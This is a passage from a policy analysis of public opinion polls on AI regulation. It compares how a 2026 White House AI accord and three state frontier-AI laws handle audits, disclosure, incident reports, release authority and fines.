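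Another explanation is that people want regulators to be independent of politicians rather than of government itself. This fits the British dialogues and the poll in which 89% supported an independent regulator. In the United States, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). That is higher than support for a "federal agency" in 2023, but three years of AI news separate the polls, so the word "bipartisan" may not explain any of the increase. A bipartisan agency also isn't necessarily independent. An agency run by both parties might appeal to people who expect each party to watch the other, but put off those who trust neither. Pollsters could test this by describing the same agency as federal, bipartisan or independent to random thirds of a sample.

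People may also pick the government because pollsters offer them nothing better. A December 2025 Fox News poll, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, gave voters more choice over who should oversee AI. The technology industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), and about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry led only because support for government oversight was divided among three options, which together drew 61%. That 61% to 28% split is very close to the AI Policy Institute's 62% to 24% for government-led standards.

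More than a quarter of voters chose the industry even though they could have picked one of three public bodies, a result that defenders of voluntary commitments can fairly cite. Women and younger voters were among those who preferred the industry. The other voters' answers were scattered, which suggests that many people want public control of AI but have no favourite institution to exercise it. The list did not include an independent agency, so it is unclear how many would have switched to one.

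### Trust in government as a predictor of support

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* used the 2023 survey of Americans to estimate how trust in governments, AI companies and AI itself was related to support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI. When trust in government was one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary) higher, support was 0.23 standard deviations higher for a slowdown and 0.20 higher for bans. The same increase in trust in AI companies was associated with support that was 0.27 lower for a slowdown and 0.11 lower for bans. For trust in AI, support was 0.37 lower for a slowdown and 0.39 lower for bans.

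These estimates compare people who have the same level of trust in companies and in AI. Without that adjustment, the relationship vanishes or reverses:

| Measure of trust in government | Outcome | Simple correlation | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of three questions | Slowdown | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| Index of three questions | Bans | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Single question on trust | Slowdown | −0.28 | 0.09 |
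| Single question on trust | Bans | −0.20 | 0.09 |

The reason is that people who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI. On the index, trust in government correlates at 0.50 with trust in companies and 0.39 with trust in AI. Ignoring demographic differences, the simple correlation between trust in government and support for a slowdown should therefore be 0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39), or about −0.05, which matches the table. People who trust government more have a reason to support a slowdown, but they usually also trust companies and AI more, which cancels out the effect on their support.

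On the single question, supporters of AI limits trusted government less than other people did, so it would be wrong to say that they are mostly people who trust government. This makes the polls less puzzling and is in line with Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country study, in which trust in government did not predict support for regulation.

The index also measures more than trust, because two of its three questions were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them to use it well. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust in governments was 3.09, slightly below the 3.42 for companies, but average agreement that governments could effectively enforce rules was 4.79. The typical respondent apparently thought governments were capable enough but not very trustworthy. Adding perceived risk from AI to the analysis reduced the estimates for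 government trust to 0.16 and 0.12, compared with 0.49 and 0.59 for perceived risk. Perceived risk predicted support for limits much better than trust in government did. These results come from a single survey about slowdowns and bans, so they can't show causation or how people would respond to enforcement of a company's safety commitments.

British evidence also suggests that support for rules doesn't depend on liking the state. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, analysed the survey in which 72% said laws would make them more comfortable with AI. They compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian:

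| What would make people more comfortable | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws that prohibit some uses and guide the rest | 76% | 70% | 77% | 67% |
| Assurance that a government regulator has found the AI acceptable | 58% | 55% | 58% | 54% |

Sippy and colleagues expected the political right to be less keen on regulation, and found that it was, but only slightly. They conclude that income and digital skills matter more than politics, which is true of the left–right divide. After adjustment for other characteristics, people with higher incomes had about 68% higher odds of choosing laws, equivalent to a rise from 65% to 76% in the share choosing them. But the gap between libertarians and authoritarians is nearly as large, at 10 points before adjustment.

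Every group also preferred laws to a regulator's assurance, by 13 to 19 points. This is some evidence against the idea that a government can reassure people by having a familiar regulator approve AI systems, but the survey didn't name a regulator, and a trusted one might have done better.

Libertarians were the most reassured by laws, even though they are wary of the state. This may be because the laws in the survey would "prohibit certain uses", and some of the uses that worry libertarians are by the state. For example, 61% of them feared that facial recognition in policing would lead to false accusations, compared with 47% of authoritarians. People can want a law to restrain the police without trusting the government that runs the police, but they have to trust a court or an independent regulator to enforce it.

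## Choosing the features that make a commitment credible to the public

Putting a familiar regulator in charge of AI may not do much for public trust, so the terms of the commitment matter a good deal. Its drafters have to decide who checks it, what gets published, who can stop a release, what the penalty is for a breach, and how the public learns the result. Polls show that Americans favour strict terms, especially independent testing. There is much less evidence on trust, and most of it comes from experiments on certification labels, which have had mixed results.

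### The accord and three state laws

The White House accord of September 2026 and three state laws combine these features in different ways. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' governor signed SB 315 in July. It takes effect on the same day, but its framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In all three states, the main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

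The table compares the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), with three state texts: the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a New York State Senate bill (2026), and the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Illinois and New York texts predate the governors' signatures, so small details may differ from the final laws.

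| Feature | Accord | Illinois SB 315 | New York RAISE Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Partial: no standards or named auditors | Present from 2028 | Absent | Absent |
| Published safety framework | Absent | Present from 2028 | Present from 2027 | Present |
| Published audit findings | Absent | Partial: with redactions | Absent | Absent |
| Incident reports to the state | Absent | Present: within 72 hours | Present: within 72 hours | Present: within 15 days |
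| Incident information for the public | Absent | Partial: anonymised, from 2029 | Partial: anonymised, from 2028 | Partial: anonymised, from 2027 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Absent | Present | Absent | Present |
| Public power to stop an unsafe release | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Fines | Absent | Present: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Present: up to $1 million, then $3 million | Present: up to $1 million per violation |

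The state laws may also make the accord partly enforceable. All three prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely claimed to be carrying out the accord's controls could therefore face a fine, but it could openly abandon the accord without breaking any of these laws.

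### Who checks

The most direct evidence on this choice comes from a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 72% of American adults thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, 48% thought the government should, and 37% chose "each company". These figures add up to more than 100%, so people could evidently choose more than one tester, and at least 20% (72 plus 48, minus 100) wanted both the experts and the government.

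When asked who should write the rules, 54% of the survey's respondents chose the government, 53% wanted companies to work together on a shared set of rules, and 16% thought each company should be allowed to write its own. This is one of the better poll results for the industry, because shared company rules were about as popular as government rules. A forced choice between "government" and "companies" would have hidden this. The result also suggests that much of the objection to self-regulation is to each company setting its own terms. The accord's signers agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which is closer to what the 53% wanted than separate company policies would be.

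These answers measure support, and the survey's figures on trust can't show whether independent testing would raise trust in AI. Of the 80% who wanted to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly, 30% trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 56% among the 9% who preferred speed. People may want rules because they are wary of AI, and nobody asked them whether a test by outside experts would change their minds.

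Gallup interviewed 3,152 adults for the survey's next wave in June 2026. California's law had taken effect since the previous wave, but trust in AI was still low and largely unchanged, according to *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026). This is only weak evidence against the law, because the law requires no outside testing and many respondents may never have heard of it.

"Independent" can also mean several things. The accord does not establish who will choose the external auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. Illinois is more specific. It prohibits the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it prohibits payment that depends on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can hire another firm the following year.

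That may not satisfy people like the British focus-group participants who suspected that a "trusted third party" was just another business. A state could address this objection by assigning the auditors itself. Illinois and New York already charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so both states could collect the auditors' fees the same way.

Somebody also has to judge whether the auditors are any good, a question Desai (2026) raises about the accord in *Schellman CEO*. The question is fair, although she has a commercial interest in the answer because her company sells accredited AI audits. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and access to technical experts, but does not set up a body to license them.

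Even an excellent auditor may be limited by the standards it has to check. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the Illinois audits check whether companies comply with their own standards. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, while one that promised more could fail. Announcing only who passed would then reward the company that promised less.

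### What certification labels do to trust

Most people will never read an audit report, but they might notice a label on a product. Scharowski and colleagues tested the effect of labels in 2023 with 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, using examples of AI with low and high stakes. Labels increased people's trust in the AI and their willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels seemed to ease worries about privacy more than worries about how well the system worked.

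Later results were less encouraging. Wischnewski and colleagues found in 2024 that seals generally did not increase trust in AI systems, except among people who trusted the issuer. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on labelling practices, concludes from studies like these that labels do not always affect trust. Unfamiliarity may be one reason. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a 2008 study in which labels had no effect, perhaps because participants didn't know or understand them. A new AI seal would also be unfamiliar at first.

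The 2024 result comes closest to showing that the certifier matters, but it concerns trust in the issuer rather than the issuer's independence. Some people may trust a famous technology company more than an independent laboratory they have never heard of. To separate the effects of trust and independence, researchers would need to show people the same label and randomly vary whether it was issued by the developer, a firm the developer pays or a public body. No such experiment had been found by early December 2026.

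People's stated trust in a certified product may also differ from how they use it. The subtitle of *Formal verification for robo-advisors* raises the possibility that mathematical proof of an automated investment adviser's behaviour is irrelevant to the trust people report but decisive for how they invest. An experiment on safety labels should therefore measure both reported trust and behaviour.

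### When a seal raises trust but not safety

The main danger of a label is that people can respond to it even when what it describes hasn't changed. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 online participants guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI, then asked about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change how people judged three specific scenarios, but the word alone made the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, as if it were a well-meaning person.

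Researchers have proposed a "trust tipping point", which *Formal verification for robo-advisors* describes as a level of trustworthiness below which labels can raise trust and above which they add nothing. If so, labels would raise trust most in the products that least deserve it. *Bridging the Communication Gap* describes the theory differently, with labels working best on moderately trustworthy systems and losing their effect at both extremes, so a label would do little for a very untrustworthy product.

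The accord's supporters expect it to reassure people. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that its controls and audits "should give people more confidence" that each lab's technology will work as intended. Whether that confidence is justified depends on how often an auditor would pass a company that had cut corners.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 60% of developers build safely and that a user should rely on a system only if the chance that it is safe exceeds 80%. An auditor passes every safe developer and a share f of the unsafe ones. The chance that a developer with a seal is safe is then

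0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4f).

If one in ten unsafe developers passes the audit, the chance that a developer with the seal is safe is 94%, and the user can rely on the seal. If half of them pass, the chance is 75% and the user should stay away. If they all pass, it is 60%, the same as without an audit. The break-even point is 37.5%, so in this example the auditor has to fail at least five out of eight unsafe developers before the user can rely on the seal, and the user can't tell from the seal whether it does.

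Defenders of audits reply that penalties and published results limit the danger, and the example shows how they could. If fines raise the share of safe developers from 60% to 90%, a user can reasonably rely on a product even if its seal is worthless. Published results let outsiders estimate f. If an auditor passed all of the first 20 developers it examined, either the industry was much safer than expected or the auditor wasn't catching much, and journalists would have reason to find out which. Illinois will provide only a handful of audits to compare, since few developers are large enough to need one. But each report must describe any material departures from the rules, which is much more informative than a pass mark.

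Both replies depend on details. A fine that companies barely notice won't change how many of them build safely, and redactions can remove the findings that outsiders need.

### What is published

In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 89% wanted companies to publish their safety-test results. Legislators have assumed that disclosure also produces trust. The California and New York texts both contain the finding that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit from access to information" about its capabilities, and the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as helping to build public trust. This assumption may be right, but neither the findings nor the announcement includes any evidence for it, and experiments on other regulators suggest that disclosure has a small effect on trust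 at best.

The more useful choice for a drafter is whether to publish a company's own account or someone else's. California and New York require the same frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The developer writes both. It must disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a model, but it can truthfully answer that none did.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois as moving from documents that companies write about themselves to proof that their processes work. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Under the accord, by contrast, the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's board.

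Companies in all three states may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. The Illinois text also appears to let a company redact the copy of the audit report that it gives to the attorney general. If the signed law works that way, the attorney general, who decides whether to sue, may see no more of the report than the public does. A drafter could fix this by requiring companies to give the state the full report and publish only the redacted one.

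### Who can stop a release

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 30% of Americans thought companies should pause developing powerful AI until someone could assess its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose, according to Sada El-Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. 14% wanted development to continue at its current pace, and 5% wanted it to speed up. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop a dangerous product. Both polls measure support, but whether people would trust a commitment more because an official could block a release is untested.

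Neither the accord nor any of the three state laws gives a public body that power. Illinois and New York prohibit large developers from operating a model in the state without a current disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not safety. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with revenue above $500 million could ignore.

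The states have some indirect influence over release decisions. A framework must cover how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. If the framework promises to hold back a model that fails a test and the company releases it anyway, the attorney general can seek a fine for the breach, but by then the model is already in use. The European Commission's power to withdraw a model is stronger, although the Commission may also act after release.

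The best argument for leaving release decisions with the company is speed. OpenAI could hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as soon as it disliked the results, whereas an agency would need the evidence first and might then have to defend its order in court. But a company can also reverse its decision quickly. A commitment could keep most of the speed by letting either the company or a public body stop a release and requiring both to agree before it goes ahead.

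### What a breach costs

Polls, including Quinnipiac's, show strong support for binding requirements, but they don't measure how large a penalty people want. The effect of a fine on trust is unknown, so the best argument for penalties is still that they change what companies do.

By that argument, the fines in the state laws matter less than the audits and publicity. Suppose keeping a promise costs a company $15 million, and breaking it would do $40 million of damage to its reputation if the public found out. The table gives the expected cost of breaking the promise.

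| Chance of discovery | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $8.2 million | $8.6 million |
| 50% | $20.5 million | $21.5 million |

Tripling the fine makes almost no difference, but an audit that raises the chance of discovery from 20% to 50% makes keeping the promise cheaper than breaking it. This works only because the finding becomes public. If the auditor told only the state, and the state collected its $1 million without announcing it, the expected cost of a breach would be $500,000. The accord may produce audits as good as Illinois' and still deter much less, because companies don't have to publish them.

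Whistleblowers can also raise the chance that violations are discovered. California and Illinois protect employees who report violations or serious dangers, but the New York text contains no such protection.

Companies that break a voluntary pledge may also face action under laws written for other purposes. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary on the accord, reports that on 30 September 2026 the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their disclosure and containment practices. The commission's general powers cover deceptive business practices, so it could act against a company that made a public safety promise it never meant to keep, even without an AI statute.

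The state laws offer little to people who want redress. Illinois and New York rule out private lawsuits under their acts, and in California only the attorney general can seek the civil penalty. Participants in the British studies wanted a way to challenge decisions and someone accountable for harm, so these penalties may deter companies without giving people like them what they asked for.

### How the public learns the result

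In 2023 nobody was responsible for telling the public whether companies had kept the White House commitments. The state laws only partly fix this. Developers must report serious incidents to the state, but the public has no right to see those reports. The agencies will publish annual summaries that combine the incidents and omit company names. California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027.

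Anonymity may encourage more companies to report honestly because it protects those that do, but it prevents readers from telling a careful developer from a careless one. If a summary described four serious incidents, a reader would have reason to trust every developer a little less, including those that had none. Anonymous summaries therefore do poorly by O'Neill's standard, which is more trust in the trustworthy and less in everyone else. A state could anonymise the first report of an incident and name the company if it failed to fix the cause by a deadline.

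There may not yet be any survey that shows whether people know these laws exist. In the Melbourne and KPMG study, 83% were unaware of any AI law or policy in their country, so awareness of three state laws with technical names is probably low. A pollster who asked about them should include an invented law as well, since some respondents will claim to have heard of anything. If 20% said they knew of the RAISE Act and 12% said they knew of the invented law, true awareness would be about 9%. (If the other 91% claimed knowledge at the 12% rate, they would supply the remaining 11 points.)

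We shouldn't attribute a change in public trust to these laws until such a survey exists. Most people will probably first hear of one of them through news that an attorney general is suing a company over a broken promise.

### Starting with a pledge and codifying it later

Starting with a pledge gives companies time to find out which safeguards work, and it can bring some protection years before a law would. There is good evidence that pledges can lead to laws. The California and New York legislatures both wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice. They also wrote that disclosure had to become mandatory because not all developers were publishing consistent and sufficient information.

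The public seems comfortable with this sequence, judging by the 71% who wanted Congress to make the 2023 commitments law. In September 2026, CBS News found that people thought companies and the government should manage AI together, and tended not to think companies would manage it responsibly by themselves.

But pledges don't automatically become laws, and the laws can be weaker than their first drafts. California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes SB 53 as "much narrower", with a light-touch approach based on transparency.

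Companies can also shape a pledge to suit themselves. AI Central argues that the accord's signers already have the safety teams, evaluators and board committees the accord describes. If Congress later made the accord compulsory, the signers would have written their own rules, while smaller rivals would have to pay to build the same structure. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting smaller companies from the main duties, as the three states do with their $500 million threshold.

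Illinois enacted compulsory audits nearly three months before the companies promised voluntary ones, so the accord is not the usual case of a pledge that leads to a law. Its best practical justification is therefore that it could bring forward audits the largest developers will have to undergo anyway. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* calls independent auditing the accord's most interesting feature and notes that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete. Auditors could use the time before 2028 to learn what is worth testing.

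Several developments would show that the companies and the government are moving from the pledge towards enforcement:

- The signers name their auditors and publish the findings before Illinois requires them to.
- The standards they develop together are specific enough for an outsider to say whether a company has met them.
- A federal bill has a start date, a public body that receives the audit reports, and a penalty.
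- The bill is at least as strict as the state laws it would replace. Illinois has written a version of this test into its own law. It will let a company comply with federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

"Codifying the accord" could reduce enforcement. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. If Congress copied the accord's four measures into a statute without fines or publication requirements, and barred states from regulating the same subject, companies would lose duties they now have in California. That statute would still count as a success if judged by a poll that asked only whether people wanted the accord "made into law".

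The accord has no deadline, but its signers had 15 months between the ceremony and the start of the Illinois audit duty. If no signer has published an outside auditor's findings by January 2028, it will be hard to argue that the accord led to independent checks any sooner than the law would have.
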